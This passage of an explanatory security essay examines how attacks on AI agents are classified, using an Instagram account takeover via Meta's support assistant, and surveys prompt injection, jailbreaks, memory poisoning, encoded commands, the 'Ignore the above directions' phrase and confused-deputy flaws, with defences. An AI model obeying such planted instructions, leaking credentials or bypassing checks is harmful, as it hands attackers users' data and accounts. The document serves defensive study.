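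NIST's categories already cover the takeovers without counting them as jailbreaks. The aims it lists for direct prompting attacks include enabling misuse, which covers jailbreaks, and violating integrity, which includes manipulating an agent's use of its tools. The second fits the Instagram case better, but it is very broad and does not identify whether the model, its instructions or the back end was at fault.

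### Compliance without circumvention

Research has found that agents sometimes carry out harmful requests that nobody has disguised, so a harmful action alone is not enough to infer that somebody jailbroke the agent.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety alignment "does not reliably transfer" once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. The survey cites three 2025 studies in which putting a model inside an agent made it significantly more vulnerable. It also found that agents built for offensive security testing get much of their power from the surrounding software, and that the underlying model often refuses the same task when asked directly.

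These findings show that agents can comply without a jailbreak, but not how often the agents of late 2026 do so. The survey's conclusion gives a direction but no rate, and developers have released several generations of models since the earliest of this work. The Fable 5 episode is more recent, but it consists of a few prompts about one kind of task, so it illustrates such compliance without measuring how common it is.

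The boundary is also not always sharp. The software around a security-testing agent may divide an attack into small steps, none of which looks alarming alone. NIST lists a similar technique, splitting sensitive words into fragments, as a form of jailbreak. If the builder chose the steps to avoid refusals, the software was designed to circumvent the model's safety training. If the builder only wanted the agent to work in an orderly way, the safety training has a gap, but nobody has attacked it.

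The Instagram assistant differs from both because the request it carried out was not harmful on its face. AgentDojo, the test environment Hofer and colleagues used, contains tasks that an attacker would like an agent to perform, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. It also presents each task as an ordinary request from the user, to check that the agent can do it. An agent that sends the calendar events at the user's request has done its job, but the same action is a security failure if a stranger caused it. Safety training mostly teaches models which content and actions to refuse, so it helps much less when two people make a request in the same words and the action is right for only one of them.

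### What the label would imply about the repair

If the takeovers were jailbreaks, the natural fix would be to make the model harder to persuade to break its rules, through more safety training or filters on its inputs and outputs. These measures can work against the attacks they are meant for. In a test Willison reported in February 2025, Anthropic put filters around a Claude model and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

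Anthropic's filters applied written rules about which content was allowed. A filter on Meta's assistant would have had to block polite requests to link an email address, which would have shut out the people the service was for, because locked-out owners would write the same thing. Moussouris made a similar complaint about Fable 5, saying that nobody could remove the ability in question without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

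More cautious training might have led the assistant to ask more questions, but a thief could have answered them. Only an ownership check would have distinguished thieves from owners, and once the back end performs that check reliably, how cautious the model is hardly matters.

Filtering might have helped against the second technique that Malwarebytes relayed, in which attackers reportedly sent prompts with hidden characters, because those prompts would at least look different from a customer's message. Some people who use the term "jailbreak" also propose repairs outside the model. Microsoft advises companies to assume that any model could be susceptible and to limit the damage in advance, and it recommends layers of protection that include identity management and controls on data access. Russinovich, writing about the Skeleton Key attack, noted that an attack on the model itself does not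 open up another user's data. An attacker can reach that data only if the system around the model already allows it. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift made the same point about Meta's assistant, telling Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

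## What counts as prompt injection

A jailbreak attacks rules that a developer trained into a model, whereas prompt injection exploits the way software passes text to the model. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and anything the agent has read as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are short pieces of text converted to numbers.

The software does put markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than those of a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. Nothing enforces it the way an operating system stops one user from opening another's files.

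### How a planted instruction takes effect

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts that he began in 2022, imagines an email assistant called Marvin. An attack on Marvin would go like this:

1. The operator's instructions tell Marvin that it can search, read and send the user's email.
2. An attacker emails the user. The message asks Marvin to find any emails about password resets, forward them to the attacker and delete the evidence.
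3. The user asks Marvin to summarise the latest emails.
4. Marvin opens the attacker's email, and the software adds its text to the sequence that already contains the operator's instructions and the user's request.
5. The model produces its next output from the whole sequence. If its training holds, it writes a summary. If not, it calls for a search for "password reset".
6. The software runs the search, because searching is something Marvin may do and the software does not know whose words led to it.

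The attacker never needs access to the mailbox. Marvin already has it, and anyone can send an email.

Models partly infer who is speaking from the style of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who ran the green-shirt experiment, call this "role confusion". Willison reports that they consider it a key challenge in dealing with prompt injection.

Developers have made these attacks much harder. Willison describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. He also reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in "auto mode", in which software rather than the user approves the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to inject instructions, and none succeeded against the three newest models.

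These results do not show that a better attacker would fail. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, using attacks that adapted to each one. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

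### How the definition developed

Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it "command injection", according to Wikipedia. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* dates the report to 3 May. The disclosure was private, and another name came into common use.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside publicly showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would stop translating if the text to be translated began with "Ignore the above directions". The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

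The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that use databases. The flaw arises when a programmer builds a database command by pasting in whatever username a visitor types. A visitor can then enter a "username" that closes the quotation marks early and adds a second command, such as one to delete the table of users. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never reads the username as part of the command.

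Willison hoped model developers would offer something similar. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted he did not know how to beat the attack reliably. By April 2023 he thought separate channels for instructions and data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the time.

Later in 2022, Perez and Ribeiro divided injections by their aim. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the model's task with another. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the operator's instructions. Willison's first post already had an example of each. Both aims concern what a model writes. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that these early schemes came before agents.

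In all these examples, the attacker typed the text directly into the application. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described attacks in which the instruction came from content the user had not written, and demonstrated them on models including GPT-4. This is called indirect injection, the kind that threatens Marvin, and it makes the user the victim rather than the attacker.

By March 2024, Willison feared it was too late to correct people's loose use of his term, but he still insisted that an attack is prompt injection only if it involves "concatenation" of trusted and untrusted text. A month earlier, Schulhoff had given up his view that jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection. According to Learn Prompting, he changed his mind during a discussion that began when Goodside presented an attack using invisible text and Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was an injection.

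Willison's definition does not depend on anyone's motives. In June 2024 he described a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life as a witty gerbil. The chatbot had retrieved the release notes for one of his programs, which contained the sample command "Pretend to be a witty gerbil". He called this an accidental injection.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The broadest definitions of prompt injection cover almost any text that gets a model to misbehave. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), a report from the identity-management company Okta, describes prompt injection as convincing a model to do something "outside its intended rules or safety guardrails", a description that covers every jailbreak.

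OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Prompt injection, listed as LLM01, has been first on its list for language-model applications in every edition since 2023. According to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups the two the same way. The company sees some logic in this, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input, but warns that the grouping can obscure differences that matter when choosing a defence.

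In Willison's example, a filter trained on jailbreaks may stop a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a grandmother's story. It may still let through a request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address, because that request is harmful only in certain applications and from certain senders.

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Its entry on this subject, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", is narrower. It covers software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. The entry classifies the flaw in the product rather than the attack.

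Damianakis and Psounis compared the classification schemes of NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP and found that they share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. They also surveyed more than 20 public datasets of attacks and found that none used a standard set of categories.

The PIAtlas classification includes an exact version of the narrow definition. It represents a model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the operator's instructions, u is the user's message and d is the data the agent reads. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as content. An attacker inserts text x into u (direct injection) or into d (indirect injection).

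For this to be an injection, the attacker must construct x so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority, and the model's response must violate either the policy in s or the original intent of u. The same text may work on one run and fail on the next, so Damianakis and Psounis express the attacker's goal as a probability. The attacker looks for the x most likely to produce a response that achieves their objective and breaks the policy. If s and u are both absent, there is nothing to override, and the attack is not an injection "however it is phrased".

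The definition relies on a ranking of authority summarised from several vendors' documents. The model developer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's instructions, the operator's and the end user's. Web pages, emails and tool results have no authority. A jailbreak targets the developer's hard rules. In a prompt injection, text overrides an instruction that ranks above it but below the developer's hard rules.

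Jailbreaks and prompt injections therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other. Someone who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection without breaking any safety rule. The grandmother story, sent to a model with no operator's instructions, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. A planted email that gets an agent to write malware would be both. The $1 Chevrolet case was an injection on this definition only if the customer got the bot to disregard an instruction from the dealer.

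The narrow definition is more useful because it identifies a cause. An engineer who hears an attack called an injection in the broad sense learns only what they probably already knew, that someone used words to get a bad result from a model.

### Different attacks under one label

Indirect injection alone may be too varied for a single label. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies it along nine dimensions, each with two categories. The paper includes a dimension only if the category affects which defences can work.

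| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source | The system's policy trusts the source, or does not |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several contain parts of it |
| Visibility | The user can see the text, or cannot |
| Interpretability | A reviewer can read the instruction directly, or must decode it |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies, or only under a stated condition |
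| Agent state | The attack leaves the agent's memory and settings alone, or changes them |
| Topic | The instruction concerns the subject of the user's task, or something else |
| Intended effect | The attacker wants different actions, or only different details or wording |
| Original task | The attacker lets the user's task succeed, or spoils it |

Chang and colleagues applied this scheme to six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. In one, a public bug report on GitHub led an agent to copy information from private projects into a public one. In another, invisible characters in a "skill", a file of instructions that the user had installed and trusted, directed Claude to run a command. In a third, the attacker put a destructive command in a PDF of setup steps that the user had asked Claude to follow. Claude rejected the command in plain text but ran it when the attacker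 encoded it.

The other three depended on what happened around the model or after it had answered. A spreadsheet cell made a model print a sequence of characters that the Mac's Terminal program then interpreted, which sent out customer data without the agent choosing a tool. A document about Albert Einstein made Microsoft's Copilot end its summary by asking whether it had been helpful. Either reply, yes or no, made Copilot store a malicious instruction in its memory. The attacker used two web pages against the programming agent Devin. The first led Devin to set up a local server for its files, and the second led it to open that server to the internet.

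A defence that works against one kind of attack may not stop another. Some systems limit what an agent may do after reading an untrusted source, but they may later treat a malicious rule in the agent's memory as trusted. A filter that inspects each page separately can miss an attack split across two pages. Restricting an agent to a planned series of actions prevents unexpected payments but does not stop a planned payment from going to the wrong account.

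Chang and colleagues picked the six cases for their variety, so the cases do not show how common each kind of attack is. They also examined nine benchmarks and found that most cover only a small part of the range of attacks. Even with all nine combined, 13% of possible category pairs had no test. A developer can therefore report strong resistance to "prompt injection" after testing against only a few kinds of it.

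The researchers also show that nobody can identify an injection from its wording alone. Suppose a document tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. An agent that sends the report has obeyed a planted instruction if the user asked for a summary, but it has done what the user asked if the request was to carry out the document's instructions.

### Was the Instagram attack an injection?

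Chang and colleagues leave out instructions that come directly from the user, so their scheme does not cover the attacker's messages to Meta's assistant. Those messages would count as direct prompt injection if they were prompt injection at all.

People who call it prompt injection usually cite the experts who spoke to Reuters. The article, however, mentions prompt injection as a general weakness of the AI systems that companies are giving more authority, and it attributes the term to unnamed experts. None of the three specialists it quotes by name uses the term. Westnedge criticised the missing access controls, and Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance was concerned about safeguards on "what the AI is authorized to do". Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, said that scams once aimed at people were now aimed at agents.

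The Decoder makes a better case for the label, arguing that a language model cannot reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious instruction because both are text. It also relays a comparison with SQL injection, in which a website treats input as a command. In Meta's case, a stranger typed text that triggered a privileged action.

Meta's own security advice gives this view some support. In October 2025, Willison reports, the company published a "Rule of Two" for agents. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The support assistant could apparently do all three. If following advice about prompt injection would have prevented the takeovers, it seems natural to call them prompt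 injection.

But one precaution can prevent several kinds of attack. Limits on what an agent can do also reduce the damage from forged documents and ordinary programming errors. Meta could also reply that it had followed the rule, which allows an agent to have all three properties if there is a "reliable means of validation", because the back-end check was supposed to provide that validation.

The comparison with SQL injection is another reason not to call this case prompt injection. The plain web form imagined earlier would send an attacker the reset link even if its code correctly separated the database command from the visitor's input, and nobody would call that SQL injection. Meta's assistant could likewise have kept instructions and data perfectly separate, treated the attacker's message as an ordinary user's request and still passed it on.

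The Decoder is right that the model could not tell a thief from an owner. However, the thief sent a request as a user, in the place where users make requests, rather than disguising an instruction as data. The thief falsely claimed to be the owner, and separating instructions from data would not have exposed that lie.

PIAtlas sorts injections by what the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason to comply, the situation or the form of the response. The Instagram message comes closest to the apparent-source category, since the attacker wrote as though the account were theirs. But that category covers text that appears to come from a higher-ranking source, such as the operator, and the account's real owner would have typed in the same chat window, with the same rank as the attacker.

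Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as an injection, but he tagged his post "prompt-injection". His 2024 test does not settle the matter by itself. Meta presumably combined its own instructions with each user's message, as nearly all chatbots do, so the assistant received trusted and untrusted text together. But that also happened whenever a real customer wrote in. To count as an injection, the untrusted text also has to override something.

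Whether the attacker's message overrode Meta's instructions depends on what those instructions said, and Meta has not published them. If they told the assistant to collect an address and pass it on, the message did not override them, and the attack was not an injection. Krebs on Security describes talk on Telegram that the bot would add an email address as part of its "standard password reset flow". This suggests that the instructions allowed it, but the people on Telegram had not seen them either.

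If Meta had told the assistant to verify ownership first, the prompt injection label would be more plausible, though still not certain. Damianakis and Psounis require text constructed to pass for a high-authority instruction, and the attackers' polite request hardly fits that description. If the assistant skipped a required step after reading the request, the simplest explanation would be that it neglected an instruction, as models sometimes do with honest users.

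Other attacks on Meta's assistants may fit better. The Decoder relays a report of a technique that went through Facebook's recovery process and still worked at the time. The attackers reportedly got the assistant to switch on a supposed "development mode" and then gave it fake evidence that someone had compromised the account. If the report is accurate, the first step looks like an ordinary direct injection, because the attackers used a user message to claim powers that only an operator could grant.

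### Attacks that contain no instruction

An attacker can also deceive an agent without telling it to do anything. In the refund example above, the courier's forged email works only because the agent still follows the shop's instruction to refund customers for damaged parcels.

This false-facts case is not an injection under the narrow definition. The refund goes against the shop's intent, but the model treated the email as evidence, not as an instruction. Kirk and Daly's broad definition does not clearly cover it either, since the agent stays within its rules.

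Planting an instruction and planting false data can lead an agent to the same error. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an invoice for $500 contains a planted line telling the agent to report a total of $50. They classify this as an injection. If the attacker had printed a false total on the invoice instead, the agent's summary would be just as wrong, but there would be no instruction to classify.

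Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this kind of attack on Claude Code in August 2026. He got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run code that used a standard Python module. That module loads another called *struct*, but Python instead loaded a malicious file of the same name from the archive. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time.

Willison at first presented this as prompt injection. After a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, he agreed that it was not a classic case and suggested another name. Rehberger's target was Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, one of the combinations that had withstood every attempt in the Trajectory Labs test. His attack shows that an agent can resist planted instructions very well and still be fooled by a deceptive environment, though a single attack does not show how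 widespread the problem is.

Kirk and Daly report what looks like another example. They built a website for an imaginary pie business, with an enquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details, and told an agent to fill in the form. The agent put its entire store of credentials into the email field, including passwords and keys to other services, although neither the form nor the researchers had asked for them.

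This was not an injection, because no planted instruction was involved. It is not a clean false-facts case either. The business was fake, but an honest pie shop would have asked for the same details on its form, so the deception does not explain the result. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have entered an email address and stopped. The fault was in the model, and because that model was small and its makers had deliberately left out the usual safeguards, the test is weak evidence about leading models. Okta also sells the remedy the report recommends, tools for controlling what agents can access.

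Another of Kirk and Daly's tests is closer to the Instagram case. They assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account somebody used to control an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent would display a secret access token on the computer's screen, but not in the chat. The attacker then reset the agent, so that it lost the earlier conversation, and asked for a screenshot, which the agent sent. The instructions came through the account the agent was supposed to obey, and the deception, as at Meta, was about who was typing.

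Facts and instructions are not always easy to separate. Willison describes a possible attack in which software documentation includes a requirement to fetch some files with a particular program before running the tests, and that program is malicious. The requirement is worded as a command, but so are many in legitimate documentation, and a programmer who asks an agent to run the tests expects it to follow them.

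Asking where the agent's goal came from helps classify these cases. Marvin's user never wanted to forward password-reset emails, so that goal came entirely from the attacker. The programmer did want to run the tests, and the documentation was false only about how to run them. By this standard, the PDF of setup steps in Chang and colleagues' collection is a borderline case, because the user wanted to complete the setup and had told Claude to follow the document.

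The difference affects what a defence has to look for. A filter that searches for planted instructions would find none in the forged courier email. To catch the fraud, the shop would have to check the email's claim against another source, such as the courier's delivery records.

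## Confused deputies and missing authorization checks

A shop that checks a courier's email against the delivery records is deciding whether to use its own authority on someone else's word. Ordinary software has to make similar decisions. The best-known example of a program that got one wrong is in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

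### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, which Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write to STAT, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

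SYSX also contained BILL, the file with Tymshare's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy finds no obvious culprit. The compiler needed to write its statistics, customers needed to choose where their output went, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. The engineers also could not easily have added a check to the compiler. Refusing to write in other directories would have broken a useful feature. The compiler could not have refused to write in SYSX, because that name did not exist when the output code was written, and some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. A rule against BILL alone would have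 left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The output code was correct until the engineers added the license.

Limiting the compiler's license to STAT, the one file it needed, instead of the whole directory would not have solved the problem. It would have protected the billing file, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the customer who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare first added a command for "switching hats", which let the compiler try to open a file using only the customer's authority, so a request for BILL would properly fail. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and resources other than files also needed protection. By then, the rule for opening a file had grown to contain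 fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's preferred solution was *capabilities*, references that carry their own permission. A capability for a file identifies the file and lets the holder use it, whereas a file name only identifies it, and anyone can type one. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each customer would pass it a capability for their own output file. The compiler would no longer handle file names, so customers could not direct it to BILL or STAT by name, and they would have no capability for either file to pass instead.

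Hardy worked for Key Logic, which held a patent on its capability-based operating system, KeyKOS. His claim that capability-based systems usually turned out smaller than conventional ones therefore deserves some caution, but his analysis of the compiler doesn't depend on that claim.

### Four weaknesses that are easy to confuse

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration has an entry for the confused deputy and entries for three related flaws.

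MITRE's *CWE-441* describes a confused deputy as a program that forwards a request without preserving who made it, so the request appears to be the program's own. This is a vulnerability only if the program has different access from the requester, the requester cannot reach the target directly, and the requester can craft a request that the program is not intended to forward for them. In MITRE's example, low-privilege code on a chip is not allowed to read certain secrets, so it tells a component that has access to copy them somewhere the code can read. The fix is for that component to forward the identity of the code that started the transfer.

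This definition is narrower than Hardy's. If the compiler had always forwarded the customer's identity, BILL would have been safe, but the compiler could not have written to STAT, because customers had no right to change it.

MITRE's *CWE-862*, missing authorization, covers software that performs an action without checking whether the requester is allowed to request it. One of its examples is a message board that correctly authenticates users by username and password, but then displays any private message whose number they supply without checking whether they are authorized to read it.

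MITRE's *CWE-639* covers software that looks up a record by an identifier from the user but doesn't stop the user from supplying someone else's. For example, a web page may list only a customer's own invoices while the server returns any invoice whose number the customer sends. The message board would also fit here. CWE-639 differs from missing authorization mainly in emphasis, as MITRE files it under incorrect authorization and expects the attacker to be logged in already.

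MITRE's *CWE-640* covers weak procedures for recovering a forgotten password. Examples include security questions with guessable answers and code that lets an attacker have the new password emailed to an address other than the user's. MITRE classifies the weakness under weak authentication.

Which of these fit the Instagram case depends partly on whether Meta's letter or the attackers' videos describe it more accurately. According to Meta, the system sent a reset link to an address not connected to the account. In the videos, the assistant first agrees to link the new address to the account.

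| Weakness | What is absent or wrong | Fits Meta's account? | Fits the videos' account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy (441) | A program forwards a request without the requester's identity | Possibly | Possibly |
| Missing authorization (862) | Nothing checks whether the requester may have the action done | Only if the check never ran | Yes, if the back end recorded the new address |
| User-supplied identifier (639) | A user reaches another person's record by supplying its identifier | Partly | Partly |
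| Weak password recovery (640) | The procedure for a forgotten password is easy to abuse | Yes | Yes |

Weak password recovery is the best fit because it applies whether Meta's version of events or the videos' version is right. Meta's version almost exactly matches the example in the catalogue. In the videos' version, the attacker also controls where the recovery message goes, but this takes an extra step.

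Missing authorization is less certain to be the right entry. Meta wrote that the system "did not properly verify" the address, which suggests that a check existed and failed but could also mean that there was no check. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* states that the check "never ran", which would make missing authorization the right entry. The videos' version fits this entry better, provided that the back end really added the address to the account, because the one-time code did not establish that the attacker had any right to change the account. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* similarly says that the chatbot treated whoever it was talking to as the owner.

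The attackers supplied an identifier by typing someone else's username, but anyone recovering an account has to name it. One of MITRE's recommended repairs, keeping the identifier out of the user's control, therefore makes no sense for a recovery form. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers also weren't logged in to accounts of their own.

It is hard to tell without Meta's design documents whether the assistant was a confused deputy in MITRE's sense. It could apparently trigger emails that a visitor could not trigger directly, and the back end may have received only the assistant's identity. But asking for a reset link was an ordinary use of the tool, so the assistant probably did not forward anything it was not supposed to. MITRE's fix would not have helped much, because people who are locked out have no verified identity to forward.

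Hardy's diagnosis has a similar problem, because his compiler mixed up its own authority with the customer's, and a locked-out visitor has no authority for the assistant to mix up with Meta's. Account recovery always means using the company's authority for someone who cannot log in. Meta's system lacked a sound way to decide when to do so. Malwarebytes was right to call the assistant a confused deputy in the sense of a program that used its greater authority for the attacker's ends, but that sense is very broad. MITRE notes that one could see a confused deputy in most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker, because the vulnerable program nearly always has some permission that the attacker wants.

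### The repair in pseudocode

The following sketch is an invented recovery function with the flaw that Meta describes:

```
recover(username, address):
    account = find_account(username)
    send_reset_link(account, address)
```

Anyone who can reach this function, through a chat or a web form, can take over any account. The repaired version has one more test:

```
recover(username, address):
    account = find_account(username)
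    if address is not in confirmed_addresses(account):
        refuse
    send_reset_link(account, address)
```

The list of confirmed addresses comes from the account record, and the visitor cannot change it through the chat. An attacker may still persuade the assistant to call the function, but the call will fail. Instructing the assistant to "verify the address first" would not give the same protection, because the assistant would then decide inside the conversation, where the attacker can influence it.

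An even simpler repair is to remove the email address from the function's inputs and always send the link to the address on file. An attacker who types a stranger's username then only causes the stranger to receive an unwanted email. MITRE likewise advises that the person asking should not control where the new password goes.

Neither repair is enough if the assistant can also add addresses to the record, as it seems to do in the videos. The attacker would add an address and then use it to recover the account. The function that adds addresses needs its own check. Stack Overflow's reconstruction of the attack gives that function an extra input for the principal (the person behind the request) and has it refuse the request unless that person owns the account. The principal comes from the authenticated session, not the chat, so no message can change it.

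That is a good design for people who are logged in, but it would turn away everyone Meta built the recovery tool for. A person who has lost the password, and perhaps access to the old email address too, has no authenticated session. The operator needs some other proof that the back end can verify, such as an identity check or a code sent to a phone number already on file. Even a check outside the conversation can fail if attackers can fake the proof it accepts, and some attackers apparently made deepfake videos to get past a check of this kind.

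Capabilities would not have solved this problem. They stop a program from using its authority on a file that its caller can name but has no right to access. A password-reset link is already much like a capability, since it identifies one account and lets whoever has it choose a new password, and Meta says its back end gave the link to the wrong person. Capabilities can't prevent that kind of error.

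### The argument that the flaw is old

The Instagram flaw looks like an old kind of weakness under almost any interpretation. MITRE's change log for weak password recovery shows that the recommended fixes haven't changed since October 2012, so the advice about email addresses predates Meta's assistant by more than ten years. Missing authorization is also very common in software without AI. It ranked fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, up five places, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

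MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products. Thirteen of them, including missing authorization, appear only in the group of general software weaknesses. The AI-specific group contains the other four, including prompt injection. MITRE remarks that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. The list reflects its editors' judgement of what is important and doesn't measure how often each flaw occurs.

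*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to doubt that a gullible model is something new. It argues that an agent is in effect an operating system, because it manages files, starts programs, loads extensions and keeps information between sessions. Operating systems acquired their protections over five decades, on the assumption that any running program might be hostile. Agents acquired the same functions in about three years, and their designers treated the model as a cooperative component, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. The title refers to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor, which operating systems reserve for their own core.

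On this view, an untrustworthy model is like any other untrusted program. Engineers have long known how to run such programs without making them trustworthy.

To test the comparison, Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in today's agents. Only 11 work in essentially the same way, and 65 are missing, most of them protections. The researchers then matched attacks on agents to older ones and concluded that none of these attacks needs a new theory. Planting false notes in an agent's memory is tampering with an unprotected store of data, and making an agent waste tokens is a denial-of-service attack. They called indirect prompt injection a confused deputy "in the original sense", since untrusted text induces a process to use authority that its user gave it.

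One of their experiments closely resembles the Instagram case as Meta explained it. They tested three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a write blocked by the file-writing tool could still succeed through the command line. The developers had put the check in one tool instead of at a point that every request must pass through. If Instagram's ordinary reset page did check addresses, as the attackers' use of the chat instead suggests, Meta made the same kind of mistake.

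Li and colleagues identify five problems for which operating systems offer no ready defence, though none involves a stranger asking for somebody else's account. An agent writes its own audit log, for example, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to falsify the evidence.

The evidence behind the map is uneven. The researchers tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms and based 84 of their verdicts on their own analysis of how agents are documented and designed. The experiments cover programming agents, not customer-service assistants, and do not measure how often attacks succeed. More importantly for this argument, Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor, leave it out of the map and do not study its errors. They can therefore show that agents lack protections that engineers already understand, but not that a model's errors are of a familiar kind.

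Missing authorization checks are an old flaw, but replacing support staff with AI agents can also make them more common. A Stack Overflow article argues that much authorization was never built into software and was left to the discretion of support staff. A company that replaces those staff with an agent removes the check without changing the back end. The article claims that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong and refused the Instagram attackers. That is doubtful, given how often fraudsters fool support staff, but people plausibly refuse some requests that no written rule covers. Even so, the article calls the failure at Meta "an ordinary engineering gap".

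### What a language model changes

The most direct reply is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that engineers should think of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". He accepts the comparison with Hardy's problem but argues that engineers can't repair a language model as they can a classical confused deputy. In his view, they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

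The compiler in Hardy's example was always supposed to use its own authority to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output. These were separate operations in the code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate operations, so a programmer cannot identify which part acts for the operator and which acts for the author of an email. David C regards special training and text markers as attempts to overlay that distinction on a technology that does not have it.

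He also worries that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. Engineers can fix SQL injection completely, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites already relied on databases without the fix, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the flaw rare. Companies are now building language models into most applications, and prompt injection has no complete fix.

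The newest models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2025, as the tests on Claude Code show. This weakens the argument in practice but not in principle, because a low failure rate is not a rule that the software enforces, and an attacker can try many times.

The reply is much stronger for prompt injection than for the Instagram case. Going by Meta's explanation, the Instagram assistant lacked evidence of who owned the account, which the back end had, but it did not mistake one person's words for another's.

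Even for injection, an insecure model need not make the system insecure, provided the model doesn't control anything that matters to the attacker. David C recommends concentrating on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has read an email from an unknown sender could then do only what an unknown sender may do. Under the same rule, Meta's assistant could have started a recovery for a stranger but could not have redirected it.

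Li and colleagues reach much the same position using operating systems theory. They apply three old criteria for a trustworthy check: nobody can bypass it, nothing it governs can alter it, and it is simple enough to verify. Rules written in a prompt meet none of these. Code that intercepts the agent's tool calls can meet the first two if it covers every route to the tools. A second model that approves the agent's actions is a weaker safeguard, because the text it judges comes from the agent and may contain the attacker's words.

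These designs work best when the decision depends on a fact that ordinary software can look up, such as the address on an account, and less well when the agent has to interpret what it reads. If the refund agent's privileges dropped to those of whoever sent the courier's email, it could not issue a refund based on any email, forged or genuine. The shop would have to let separate software approve refunds by checking the courier's own records, and where no record existed, somebody would still have to judge the evidence.

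Li and colleagues gave programming agents tasks that depended on the date, such as deciding whether to renew a certificate. A false date in a note changed none of the decisions in 30 runs, because the agents could check the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time and the agents had no independent source to check it against, they accepted it in all 15 runs. The researchers recommend supplying the time through a channel that the model cannot override and making time-dependent decisions outside the model.

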